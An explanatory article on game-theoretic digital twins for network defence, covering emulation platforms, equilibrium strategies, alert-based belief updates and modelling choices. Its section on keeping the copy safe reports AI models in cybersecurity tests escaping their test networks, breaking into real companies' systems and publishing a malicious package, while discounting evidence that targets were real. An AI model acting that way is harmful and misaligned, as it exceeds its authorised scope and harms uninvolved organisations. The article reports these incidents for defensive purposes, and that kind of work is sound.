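# Simulating cyberattacks and forecasting attackers with game-theoretic digital twins

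## What a game-theoretic digital twin is

A game-theoretic digital twin is a virtual copy of a specific computer network in which a simulated attacker and a simulated defender each choose their moves by considering what the other may do. Network operators can use one to rehearse attacks, estimate an intruder's next move and compare defences before changing the real system. The idea combines two older lines of work. Engineers have long built replicas of machines to learn how the machines behave under stress. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions, dates back to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann, and researchers began applying it to network security in the early 2000s.

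Large networks are too complex to keep every intruder out, so their owners also need good ways to respond to intrusions. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, describes how operators read a stream of alerts, many of them false, and weigh the harm an attack might do against the harm of interrupting service. For example, shutting down infected machines helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, but it is a drastic step if the alert is wrong. Operators can't test such responses on a live network without causing the disruption they want to avoid, so it is attractive to test them on a copy.

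### The copy

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular system, kept up to date with measurements from that system. An early example came in 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 and NASA altered its simulators to match the damaged spacecraft, then used them to work out how to respond. Michael Grieves later introduced the term "digital twin" and, according to *On Digital Twins in Defence* (2025), credited it to John Vickers of NASA. Around 2012, NASA and the US Air Force were using twins to diagnose and predict the condition of their equipment. Cheap networked sensors then made the approach affordable elsewhere.

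Digital twins came late to security. Empl, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins in Security Operations*, surveyed 201 publications on the subject and found one from 2017, 60 from 2021 and about 35 a year after that, in a search that ended in January 2024. Most of the cases are factories and power systems, so many of these twins copy a physical process as well as the network that controls it. Empl and colleagues describe a security twin as one that uses both live and historical data, follows its counterpart throughout its life, and can either replicate what the counterpart is doing or simulate what it might do.

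Simulators, emulations and test labs are older tools that resemble a digital twin. A simulator is a fast mathematical model that runs no real software. It may represent a server by a single number that records whether it is compromised, and it can simulate an attack in milliseconds. An emulation runs the real software in virtual machines or containers (lightweight, isolated packages of software). It reproduces timing quirks and bugs that a simulator leaves out, but every command takes as long as it would on a real machine. A test lab uses actual equipment or close substitutes for it. Labs are the most realistic in principle, though *Digital twin application in lifecycle security of critical infrastructures*, a review of 43 papers, notes that they often don't reproduce the complexity of real installations and are expensive to maintain.

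A digital twin is tied to one particular system. A simulator of a generic office network is not a twin, but it becomes one, or part of one, if its operators feed it the machine inventory, traffic and alert rates of a specific hospital and keep updating them as the hospital's network changes. A twin can contain both a simulator and an emulation, and the ones in this field usually do.

Authors use the word much more loosely than this. A popular scheme, set out in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), sorts copies by the data that flow automatically between copy and original. A "digital model" has no such flow, a "digital shadow" receives data from the real system, and a "digital twin" also sends changes back. Many published twins do not meet this definition. *Synchronization in Digital Twins for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reported that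 most designs proposed until then did not synchronise with the physical system at all. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) finds that people still use "twin" as an umbrella term for shadows and even plain models. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) describes a one-way shadow, on the grounds that security concerns make it very unlikely that a twin could control the real system, but still uses the word "twin". Hammar defines a digital twin as a virtual replica of an operational infrastructure and does not mention a live link.

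The missing return channel does little harm when the copy is used to rehearse attacks. Leaving it out may even be prudent, since an intruder could capture a copy that automatically controls the real network. The flow of data into the copy matters more. If the copy isn't updated when somebody adds a server or changes a firewall rule, its answers describe a network that no longer exists. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, Farooq and Zhu (2025) propose a simple score for how closely the copy tracks the network. They divide the distance between the real and copied states at each moment by the largest error they allow, average the result over time and subtract it from 1. A score near 1 means close tracking.

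### An attacker who adapts

Even a perfect copy of a system needs a model of the attacker to simulate an attack. The simplest model is one or more scripted attacks, each with a probability. Farooq and Zhu call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. If scenario *i* has probability *p(i)* and causes loss *L(i)* under a given defence, the expected loss is the sum of *p(i)* × *L(i)* over all scenarios, and the analyst prefers the defence with the smallest expected loss. The method suits random failures, whose frequency doesn't depend on the defence. But an intruder who finds one route guarded can take another, so the probabilities change with the defence that the analyst is trying to judge.

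A game replaces the fixed probabilities with a second decision-maker. Each player has a set of strategies, and each strategy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the player has seen so far. Each player also has a payoff, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. The route game, a small invented example, shows what the second decision-maker changes.

An attacker can enter a company's network by its web server or by an employee's workstation. A successful attack by the web server costs the company 10, in whatever unit it likes, and one by the workstation costs 6. The defender has the staff to watch only one route closely. An attack on the watched route is caught 80% of the time and an attack on the other route 20% of the time, and a caught attack costs nothing. Each expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the attack gets through:

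| | Attacker uses web server | Attacker uses workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches web server | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 |
| Defender watches workstation | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 |

If the attacker's payoffs are these losses and the defender's are their negatives, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Suppose the company's records show that past attacks were split evenly between the routes. A scripted analysis gives an average loss of 3.4 for watching the web server and 4.6 for watching the workstation, so the defender watches the web server. An attacker who notices this switches to the workstation, and the loss is 4.8 instead of the expected 3.4. In game theory, attacking the workstation is the attacker's best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a defender who always watches the web server. The defender's best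 response to the switch is to watch the workstation, and the attacker's best response to that is to go back to the web server, for a loss of 8.0. This cycle can continue forever because in every cell of the table, one of them would have done better by choosing differently.

The way out is a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender watch the web server with probability *p*. An attack by the web server then costs 2.0*p* + 8.0(1 − *p*) = 8 − 6*p* on average, and an attack by the workstation costs 4.8*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*) = 1.2 + 3.6*p*. The first falls as *p* rises and the second grows. The attacker will take whichever is larger, so the defender does best where the two are equal:

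8 − 6*p* = 1.2 + 3.6*p*, which gives *p* = 6.8 / 9.6 ≈ 0.708.

At that point the expected loss is 3.75 by either route. The defender should watch the web server 70.8% of the time, choosing unpredictably each day. A defender who always watches the web server loses 4.8 to an attacker who adapts, so randomizing reduces the loss without extra staff or equipment. But a defender who chooses by tossing a fair coin loses even more, 5.0, to an attacker who always uses the web server.

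The attacker solves a similar problem by choosing *q*, the probability of attacking by the web server. The expected loss is 4.8 − 2.8*q* if the defender watches the web server and 1.2 + 6.8*q* if the defender watches the workstation. These are equal at *q* = 3.6 / 9.6 = 0.375, and the loss is again 3.75. When the defender watches the web server 70.8% of the time and the attacker attacks by it 37.5% of the time, each strategy is a best response to the other, meaning that neither side can do better by changing alone. Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium after John Nash, who introduced the concept around 1950.

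The attacker targets the web server only three times in eight, even though success there is worth far more, because the defender also knows its value and guards it most of the time. On average, attacking it is therefore worth no more than attacking the workstation. If the attacker targets the web server more often, the defender's best response is to watch it constantly, which cuts the attacker's expected gain from 3.75 to 3.4 at *q* = 0.5 and to 2.0 at *q* = 1. Close watching saves the company 6.0 on each web-server attack and 3.6 on each workstation attack, so the defender gains nothing by favouring either machine only when web-server and workstation attacks come in the ratio 3.6 to 6.0.

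The defender's equilibrium strategy loses 3.75 whichever of the two routes the attacker takes, so it protects equally against skilled and unskilled attackers. It also means the defender cannot benefit from an attacker's mistakes. Against a crude intruder who always tries the web server, a defender who had correctly forecast that habit would lose only 2.0. A defender who acts on a wrong forecast can lose 4.8 or 8.0. The defender therefore has to decide how far to trust a forecast, using the guaranteed loss of 3.75 as a baseline.

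The answer also depends on what the attacker wants. Hammar assumes a zero-sum game, partly because a defender rarely knows the attacker's goal and partly because such games are easier to solve. Farooq and Zhu allow the two sides to have different aims, since an attacker may care about the cost of an attack or the risk of detection, which do not affect the company's loss in the same way. They describe two calculations. The worst-case calculation minimises the largest loss that any attacker could cause, while the other finds an equilibrium between the two sides' aims. The equilibrium is less pessimistic, but it depends on guessing the attacker's motives correctly. In the route game both calculations give 3.75, because they always agree in zero-sum games of this simple kind.

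### Rehearsing attacks and watching the live system

The route game is a rehearsal, run ahead of time and entirely in the copy, so the simulated attacker can do no damage. Empl and colleagues observe that such simulations need not run in real time, so analysts can run many of them in parallel. A twin can also run alongside the live system at the same speed, so that analysts can detect an intrusion from a mismatch between the two. Rehearsal needs a copy that behaves correctly under attacks that have not yet happened, while live detection needs fresh data that the attacker has not tampered with.

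An earlier study by Xu and Easwaran (2020), *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows how a game enters the second use. A machine such as a robot arm estimates its own position and speed from its sensors, and an attacker who falsifies the estimate can steer the machine off course. Xu and Easwaran give the twin a second set of sensor readings, less accurate than the first but protected by cryptography. The machine's controller does not use those readings, so the protection does not slow it down. The twin computes its own estimate and measures how far it is from the machine's, relative to the gap that ordinary noise would produce. A gap below a lower threshold counts as normal, and one above an upper threshold always raises an alarm. A gap between the two is suspicious, and the twin's operators need a rule for how much suspicion to tolerate.

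Xu and Easwaran find that rule by treating the exchange as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other decides whether the sender is honest. The twin holds a belief, the probability that the machine's estimator is honest, and updates it after each comparison. It accepts estimates in the first two bands while its belief is above a cut-off. The attacker wants to push the estimate as far as possible from the truth but gains nothing if the twin rejects it.

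At the only equilibrium, the attacker escapes detection. In Xu and Easwaran's experiment, noise alone stays below the lower detection threshold about 95% of the time. The attacker therefore tampers mildly 95% of the time and more heavily the other 5%, so the defender's belief never changes. As in the route game, the attacker mixes the two in the proportion that denies the defender an advantage. The defence still limits the attack, because the defender accepts falsified data only if it is close to the twin's own estimate. Xu and Easwaran prove that the damage has a fixed limit, however long the attack lasts. The proof assumes a linear system, and the defence fails if the attacker gets into the protected channel. They tested it only in a computer simulation of a two-link arm drawing a half circle.

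Both uses leave the decision to act outside the twin, which is still the usual arrangement. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences for industrial control systems, describes most security twins as passive or diagnostic. A few already adjust a physical plant's controls during an attack, but *BALLAST* argues that twins should also check whether an automatic change to the network's defences is safe before anyone applies it to the plant.

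### The working cycle

The rehearsal use follows a cycle, which Hammar has built into an open-source platform called CSLE. The defender first makes a running copy of the network, then launches attacks and responses inside it and measures the results, such as how many alerts each attack sets off. In the route game, this step would produce the 80% and 20% figures. The defender uses the measurements to set the numbers in a game, which in real cases usually has many steps, and runs a fast simulator to find good strategies for both sides. The defender then tries the resulting strategy in the running copy, where delays and software faults that the game left out can make it work less well, and revises the game if necessary. Farooq and Zhu describe a similar loop, in which the defender adjusts the defence and solves the game again whenever the simulated loss or downtime exceeds an acceptable limit.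 Measurement errors can lead to a worse strategy. If close watching catches 70% of attacks in the route game instead of 80%, the best mixture moves from 70.8% to 77.5% on the web server, and a defender who keeps the old mixture can lose 4.46 when 4.13 was achievable. New machines, patches and attack methods also change the numbers, so the defender has to update the copy and repeat the cycle.

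## Building the copy of the network and measuring it

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), the newest account of the platform, describes a configuration file that lists the real network's machines, the services they run and the connections between them. The CSLE platform automatically builds a running copy of the network from this file. Hammar calls this copy the digital twin, but it is only the emulation half of one.

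### The running copy

Each host becomes a container with the same operating system, services and weaknesses as the original, and with limits on its processor time and memory. Switches also become containers and run real switching software, so a defender can reroute traffic in the copy much as on the real network. One of Hammar's examples has 64 nodes: 25 switches, 16 computing servers, 8 application servers, 8 decoy machines, 4 administration systems and 3 gateways. It fits on a single large server with 24 processor cores and 768 GB of memory.

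Virtual links join the containers, and the operator can set each link's capacity, delay, variation in delay and packet loss rate. By default, links between servers carry 1 gigabit per second without loss, while links to outside clients carry 100 megabits per second and lose 0.1% of packets, rising to 1% in random bursts. Hammar took these values from published measurements, one from 1997, of company and wide-area networks. A defender copying a particular network would do better to measure that network's links, because delays affect how fast an attack moves and how soon alerts arrive.

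The copy also needs users, because in an empty network every alert would point to the attacker. CSLE starts scripted clients at random times using a Poisson process, which models independent arrivals at a steady average rate. Each client uses a sequence of services and then leaves. In one experiment in Hammar's thesis, an average of 20 clients arrive every 30 seconds and use web, chat, database and file-transfer services.

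Attackers are programs that carry out actions from a fixed list, such as scanning, guessing passwords and exploiting known flaws. The thesis has a novice, an experienced and an expert attacker. The novice sets off the most alerts and is stopped by one defensive action, while stopping the expert takes three. The defender also runs real commands. In this experiment, the first restores stolen user accounts, the second blocks addresses flagged by the intrusion detection system, and the third closes the gateway to all incoming traffic, which also locks out the clients.

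Every device runs a monitoring agent, a small program that reads local measurements and sends them to a central stream. The stream carries thousands of readings per time step, and its volume grows in proportion to the number of devices. The agents add about 6% to processor use and 1% to memory use. This overhead has to be low because an agent that slowed its host would distort the timing that the copy is meant to reproduce. Commands to the devices travel over a separate management network so that they don't mix with the traffic under study.

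### From alerts to probabilities

The operator estimates the probabilities used in the game from the emulation's logs. This is called system identification, which means fitting a mathematical model to measurements of a system. The operator runs attack and defence sequences on the copy, counts the alerts in each period, and estimates how likely each alert level is with and without an intrusion. The operator knows exactly when each attack began because they launched it, whereas the exact start of an attack on a live network is seldom known.

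An invented example shows what the result looks like. Suppose an operator records 10,000 periods without an intrusion and 10,000 with one:

| Alerts in a 30-second period | Without an intrusion | During an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 (70%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Medium | 2,500 (25%) | 3,500 (35%) |
| High | 500 (5%) | 2,500 (25%) |

A high reading is five times as likely during an intrusion as when there is none, but it is far from proof. If the defender initially believes there is a 1% chance that an intruder is inside, the odds are 1 to 99. One high reading multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 99, which raises the belief to 4.8%. A second raises it to 20% and a third to 56%. The calculation ignores the chance that an intrusion starts in the meantime, and it treats the readings as independent. If alerts come in bursts for reasons unrelated to an intrusion, three high readings in a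 row are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

The example also shows why the operator needs so many periods. With only 100 periods without an intrusion, the 5% figure would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so the factor of five could easily come out as 3.6 or 8.3. With 10,000 periods, the typical error is about 0.2 points.

For one of his games, Hammar recorded 23,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about eight days of running time. For each period, he added up the alerts, weighted by priority, to get a total between 0 and 22,000. He then fitted one smooth curve to the totals from normal operation and another to those from intrusions, because raw counts would give a probability of zero to any total that had not occurred. The curves are Gaussian mixtures, or weighted sums of bell curves, with one bell curve for normal operation and three for intrusions. They overlap heavily,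 with most totals below 5,000 in both cases, but only intrusions often produce much larger ones.

Some attacks trigger fewer alerts than others. *Automated Intrusion Response* (Hammar, 2024) plots the alerts for ten kinds of attack separately, on a scale that runs to about 20,000 for password guessing but 8,000 for exploiting a single flaw. The fitted probabilities therefore depend on which attacks the operator chose to run. A defender who measured mostly attacks that trigger many alerts would be too slow to suspect one that triggers few.

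An operator cannot learn from the copy how often attackers turn up. In one of Hammar's models, an intrusion starts with a probability of 1% in each period, or after 50 minutes on average. He chose that value for the experiment rather than estimating it for a real company. To see how much a wrong value matters, Hammar changed the probability in the simulator but left it at 1% in the emulation. The simulator's forecast of the defender's results changed noticeably, but the strategies trained with the wrong values did almost as well in the emulation as those trained with the correct one.

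Hammar also proves a limit on the harm that a wrong model can do. Suppose that, for every state and pair of actions, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most α, adding up the differences over all possible next states. Then the expected total reward in the simulator differs from the true one by at most

αγβ / (1 − γ)²,

where β is the largest reward or loss possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With Hammar's γ of 0.99 and an α of 0.01, the limit is 99β. But the total can never be more than 100β above or below zero, so the theorem still allows an enormous error. Hammar himself calls the limit conservative, and the experiment is the better evidence.

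Measurements also go out of date. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) proposes a model that the operator refits periodically from new measurements. The method selects which changes to try on the system to learn from. In one test, it kept only a short buffer of data, dropping the oldest first, so the model adapted quickly after the system changed. Refitting the model this way comes closer to a digital twin in the strict sense than measuring the system once.

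### A fast simulator and a slow emulation

A training program may need to try millions of attacks and responses, and each can take several minutes in the emulation. The simulator uses random draws instead of running them. It takes the current state, such as "intruder inside", and the actions of both sides, draws the next state, and then draws an alert count from the fitted curve for that state. The simulator represents client activity only through these curves, so if the workload on the real network changes, the simulated alerts are wrong until somebody measures again.

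Le and Stadler (2026) carried out the whole procedure for an industrial plant in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*. (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control industrial equipment.) The plant has two water tanks, each with its own controller, and three supervisory computers from which staff can run both. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the tanks. The defender can reset a computer, a tank's control process or everything. A reset removes the attacker's access by changing addresses and passwords, but it may interrupt production.

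Le and Stadler built the emulation from containers, with open-source controller software and the communication protocol that real plants use. Its background traffic comes from office clients using the supervisory computers, routine exchanges between those computers and the controllers, and occasional engineering work. The attack programs vary the details of each action so that the same type of attack does not always leave the same trace. The defender sees only counts of data packets between different parts of the network.

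The measurements ran for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or 14 days, which was far too short for the full model. Le and Stadler counted 52,500 combinations of system state and defender action and estimated that each would need about 2,000 readings. That is roughly 10⁸ readings, which would take about a century at 30 seconds each. They therefore assumed that the traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. This assumption makes the measurements sufficient but the simulator less realistic. In the simulator, an intruder who has taken over a computer but is inactive produces the same traffic as no intruder at all, and a reset doesn't change the traffic, although in the emulation it sends new addresses around the plant.

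The simulator is necessary because training in the emulation would take too long. Each training run had 500 rounds of 100 simulated attacks, and each attack lasted 100 steps, or five million steps in total. At 30 seconds a step, one run would take almost five years in the emulation. In the simulator, it took about an hour on a laptop processor. Le and Stadler then tested each finished strategy in the emulation, where 20 attacks by one type of attacker took about 17 hours.

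Le and Stadler trained the defender against an attacker who heads straight for the tanks, one who explores first, and one who avoids recently reset machines. The best strategy used an estimate of how far the intruder had got, which the defender updated at every step. In the emulation it performed almost as well as an idealised defender who could see everything, and better than strategies that looked only at the latest traffic counts. It did worse in the emulation than in the simulator, as they had expected, because they had tuned it to the simulator's simplifications, such as both sides acting at the same instant and with immediate effect. The results hold for this one plant, and the model does not yet include safety rules that might forbid a reset at a dangerous moment. The study also does not model a full game, since even the third attacker adapts by a fixed rule and does not look for the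 best response to the defender.

### How much to copy

The plant is small enough to copy whole, but a large company has thousands of machines. Hammar copies selectively, and his platform focuses on Linux systems, so it would be a poor fit for an office full of Windows computers. Choosing by hand what to copy takes time and judgement. *SCyTAG* (Tayouri, Duani and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice with an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an intruder could take from one weakness to the next.

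SCyTAG takes a published attack report and a description of the company's network. It turns the network's layout, firewall settings and installed software into logical facts, such as which host may connect to which, and looks up the software in a public database of known flaws. A language model extracts the attackers' techniques from the report, in order. MulVAL, an existing program, combines the facts with rules for those techniques and works out the routes by which the attack could succeed. Where several routes lead to the same result, SCyTAG picks one at random. It then emulates the hosts on the remaining routes, along with the firewalls, gateways and directory servers they depend on, and launches the attack in that emulation.

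Tayouri and colleagues compared full and trimmed copies of a real office network and an invented bank, then enlarged the bank to see when the full copy would fail:

| Network | Nodes, full copy | Nodes, trimmed copy | Saving in processor use | Saving in memory | Saving in energy (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK office | 54 | 10 | 19% | 4% | 50% |
| Bank | 95 | 12 | 48% | 66% | 62% |
| Enlarged bank | 1,471 | 12 | full copy failed | full copy failed | full copy failed |

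The attack also ran faster, taking 456 seconds instead of 736 for the office and 252 instead of 337 for the bank. The full copy of the enlarged bank took more than two hours to start and used up to 15 of the test machine's 16 GB of memory before the operating system shut the program down, though Hammar's server has 48 times as much memory. The trimmed copy of the enlarged bank was identical to that of the smaller bank because the attack was the same. The size of a trimmed copy depends on the attack and hardly at all on the size of the company.

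All eight attack steps that worked in the full copy of the office network also worked in the trimmed copy, as did all three in the bank network. This comparison covers only the attacker's side. SCyTAG leaves out any part of the network that the attack doesn't touch, as well as intrusion detection systems, which Tayouri and colleagues suggest adding later. A trimmed copy can show whether an attack would succeed, but it can't provide the alert probabilities needed for a game, because those depend on detectors and ordinary users.

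Another obstacle is that SCyTAG keeps only one route, chosen at random. Suppose the web server and the workstation in the route game both led to the same database. SCyTAG might copy only the web server, and a defender who secured it would see the attack fail and conclude that the database was safe, even though the workstation still led to it. Tayouri and colleagues advise skipping this reduction when the aim is a complete list of missing defences. A game also needs the other routes, because an attacker who adapts will look for them.

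The logic may require facts that are in no inventory, such as that a user is careless, and SCyTAG adds these itself. For the office, it added 112 to the 146 it had read from the network's documents, so an attack's success in the copy depends on those assumptions. Tayouri and colleagues also infer that an attack which fails in the copy would fail in the real network, but this holds only if the company's records are complete. A forgotten server would appear in neither the attack graph nor the copy.

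### Keeping the copy safe

A good copy of the network gathers in one place what an intruder would otherwise have to discover piece by piece. SCyTAG's list of facts alone names the hosts, the permitted connections and the known flaws. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) points out that the more accurate a twin is, the more it reveals to an attacker who gets hold of it. The attacker can run the simulation repeatedly until an attack works, without the owner's detectors recording anything. The attacker can also secretly change the twin's settings so that the defender prepares for the wrong network.

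If the twin also has a return channel, the intruder can use it to reach the real equipment. Suhail and colleagues recommend strict control over who may read or change the twin, a tamper-proof record of every change (they suggest a blockchain) and careful disposal, because an old twin still describes much of its successor. Their analysis covers what could happen and reports no actual theft. Even so, a company would restrict access to its list of unpatched servers, and it should protect a twin at least as carefully.

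An attacker inside the copy can also escape from it. Hammar's scripted attackers can take only the actions on their list, but AI agents choose their own, and in 2026 several left their test networks and entered real ones. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the review found, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth.

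These tests measured the models' hacking skills on fictional networks, not copies of a client's. In all four cases the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database of production data. In another the model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. A third model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the system was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

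Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models took real systems for part of the exercise because their instructions implied it. After closer study, it found that the models had also discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated replay of the software-repository case, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An operator therefore can't rely on an AI attacker to notice that it has left the copy of the network and stop. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test networks had been cut off from the internet as intended.

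A twin of a real company carries more risk because its hosts may have the company's real names and addresses. If the copy has an open path to the internet, an AI attacker that follows one of those names could reach the company's live network. Building the twin can open such a path. SCyTAG, for example, downloads some of the software for its copied hosts when they first start, so the operator has to close that connection before any AI attacker begins work. Anthropic also advises checking every possible route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the test and telling the model which systems it may attack.

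Operators sometimes provide internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had been given such access and took unauthorised actions online. Rehearsing an attack on a copied network seldom requires a live connection, because scripted clients can stand in for the outside world, as they do in CSLE.

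## Writing the network down as a game

Measurements from the copy show how often alerts appear and how often attacks succeed. To work out what each side should do, the modeller also has to specify what can happen, what each side can do, and how good or bad each outcome is. Modellers usually write this as a partially observable stochastic game, a game with many steps in which chance affects what happens and neither side sees the whole state.

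At every step the network is in some state *s*. The defender takes an action *d* and the attacker an action *a*, and chance moves the network to a new state *s′* with probability *f*(*s′* | *s*, *d*, *a*). Each player then receives a payoff and an observation *o*, such as an alert count, which appears with probability *z*(*o* | *s′*). Each player looks for the strategy with the largest expected total

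*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is that player's payoff in the first step, *r*₂ in the second, and so on, and γ, the discount factor, makes later payoffs count for less.

A very small example comes from Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*:

| Part of the game | In Hammar and Stadler's example |
|---|---|
| States | No intrusion, intrusion under way, game over |
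| Defender's actions | Intervene or wait |
| Attacker's actions | Begin the intrusion, continue or break off |
| Observations | The defender sees alerts; the attacker sees everything |
| Payoffs | The defender gains by stopping an intrusion, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses |

### States, actions and time

The formula for *f* uses only the current state and the two actions, so the state must record anything from the past that still matters. Suppose an intruder steals a password from a workstation and the defender then resets the machine. If the state records only which machines are compromised, the simulated intruder loses a password that a real one would keep, and the simulated defender will rely on resets too much. But every added detail multiplies the number of states. Ten machines that are each clean or compromised have 1,024 possible states, and the 64 nodes of Hammar's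 emulated network would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Leaving an action out of the game causes larger errors than leaving out a detail. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates risk from catalogued software flaws and notes that such a catalogue omits phishing, stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers. In the route game, a modeller who forgot the workstation would advise watching the web server all the time and predict a loss of 2.0, but an attacker who came in through the workstation would cause a loss of 4.8.

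Actions can also be too coarse. If the only way to isolate a laptop in the model is to cut off its whole department, the defender will tolerate an intruder for longer than necessary. But very fine actions are hard to learn because there are so many of them. CAGE 2, a popular training simulation with 13 machines, has six kinds of defensive action, and 145 possible actions once details and targets are included. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew its guidelines from a workshop of 25 specialists, recommends starting with a small problem, checking the actions against realistic emulation and adding detail gradually.

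The transition probabilities set how often each action works. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), a simulator for attack and defence games, describes each exploit by the machine configurations it works on, its duration, its chance of success and its effect. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) simplifies this in one of its two simulators by making every attack succeed, to represent the strongest possible attacker. This assumption is cautious, but a model that uses it can't measure the value of hardening a machine, because hardening works by making attacks fail.

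Steps are also an approximation, because a network does not pause between them. Hammar makes one step equal to one monitoring interval, for example 30 seconds. If a step is too long, the record can miss events within it. An attacker may take over a third machine and the defender may restore it before the step ends, so the record shows two compromised machines throughout. Bates and colleagues therefore scored each step by its worst moment.

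They also varied the order of moves. In a 50-machine network where the attacker always moved first, their best defenders held the average to 0.9 compromised machines. When the order was random and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the best average was 18.0. Part of the increase arises because an attacker who moves twice in a row is harder to beat, but real attackers don't take turns with defenders. Hicks and colleagues recommend letting actions overlap and take different lengths of time or, if the modeller keeps fixed turns, testing how much the results depend on the order.

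The step length and the discount factor γ need to be chosen together. With 30-second steps and a γ of 0.99, a payoff loses half its weight in about 35 minutes, and a theft a day later counts for practically nothing. For a theft tomorrow to have half the weight of one today, γ would have to be about 0.99976. Heavy discounting is a problem when intruders stay in a network for months before they act. A game that ends after a short, fixed time has the same flaw, because the defender learns to ignore whatever happens afterwards.

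Observations in the game should be limited to what a real defender could see. Hicks and colleagues warn against "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines read directly from the simulator. A strategy that relies on one can't be used on a real network, where that information isn't available. The opposite mistake is to reduce detailed logs to one bit per machine, which trains a simulated defender who knows less than the real staff do.

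The modeller also decides what the attacker sees. Hammar assumes an attacker who sees everything, including the defender's alerts, and defends this as a worst case and as realistic for insiders. But this attacker recognises every decoy, so deception has no benefit in the game. In CyGym, the attacker starts without a map of the network and has to probe to build one.

### Belief

A defender who cannot see the state has to act on a belief, updated after each reading as in the earlier example with the alert counts. Suppose the belief that an intruder is inside starts at 2%, and a burst of alerts appears in 60% of steps with an intrusion and 5% of steps without one. After one burst, the belief is

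(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.197, or about 20%.

Repeating the calculation from 19.7% gives about 75% after a second burst. A quiet step after that lowers the belief to 55%.

The full update also allows for what both players may have done since the last observation. If the defender took action *d* and then saw *o*, the new belief in state *s′* is proportional to

*z*(*o* | *s′*) × Σ *b*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *f*(*s′* | *s*, *d*, *a*),

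where *b* is the old belief, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the attacker takes action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all old states and attacker actions. The defender then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum is a forecast of the new state before the alerts arrive. For example, a reset that expels an intruder nine times out of ten cuts a belief of 75% to 7.5% before the defender sees anything new.

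The formula contains π, so a belief is only as accurate as the assumed attacker strategy. Suppose the 60% figure describes an intruder who is active in every step. An intruder who is active in a random half of the steps, and looks like an empty network in the rest, sets off bursts in 32.5% of steps. Two bursts should then raise the belief to 46%, not 75%. The error is more dangerous after quiet steps, because the defender underestimates the chance of an intrusion. After one burst and five quiet steps, a defender who assumes constant activity puts that chance at 0.3%, when the correct figure for the half-active intruder is 2.3%.

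The attacker's best strategy in turn depends on how the defender reacts to alerts, so the two strategies have to be worked out together. Hammar looks for an equilibrium in which the defender's beliefs are consistent with the strategy the attacker actually uses. The belief then summarizes the whole history of alerts, so the defender's strategy only has to specify an action for each belief, often with a simple threshold. In large networks, even updating the belief takes too much computation, so Lanier and Vorobeychik use a short record of recent observations instead in CyGym.

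### Pricing the outcomes

Payoffs need a common unit, but any unit will do, because the best strategy depends on the ratios between losses, such as how many hours of downtime are as bad as one stolen database. Doubling both losses in the route game, for example, leaves the best mixture at 70.8%.

Lost work is the easiest item to price because companies keep records of it. If an ordering system brings in $6,000 an hour, a reset that stops it for ten minutes costs up to $1,000, less whatever customers buy later. CyGym accounts for lost work by crediting the defender for each job that a machine completes. Staff time also adds to the cost of defending.

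Many training simulations use round numbers instead. Hicks and colleagues give the example of −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. With these numbers, a compromised receptionist's laptop counts the same as a compromised customer database, and 20 uneventful steps make up for one compromised machine. A program trained on them will look for strategies that exploit such equivalences.

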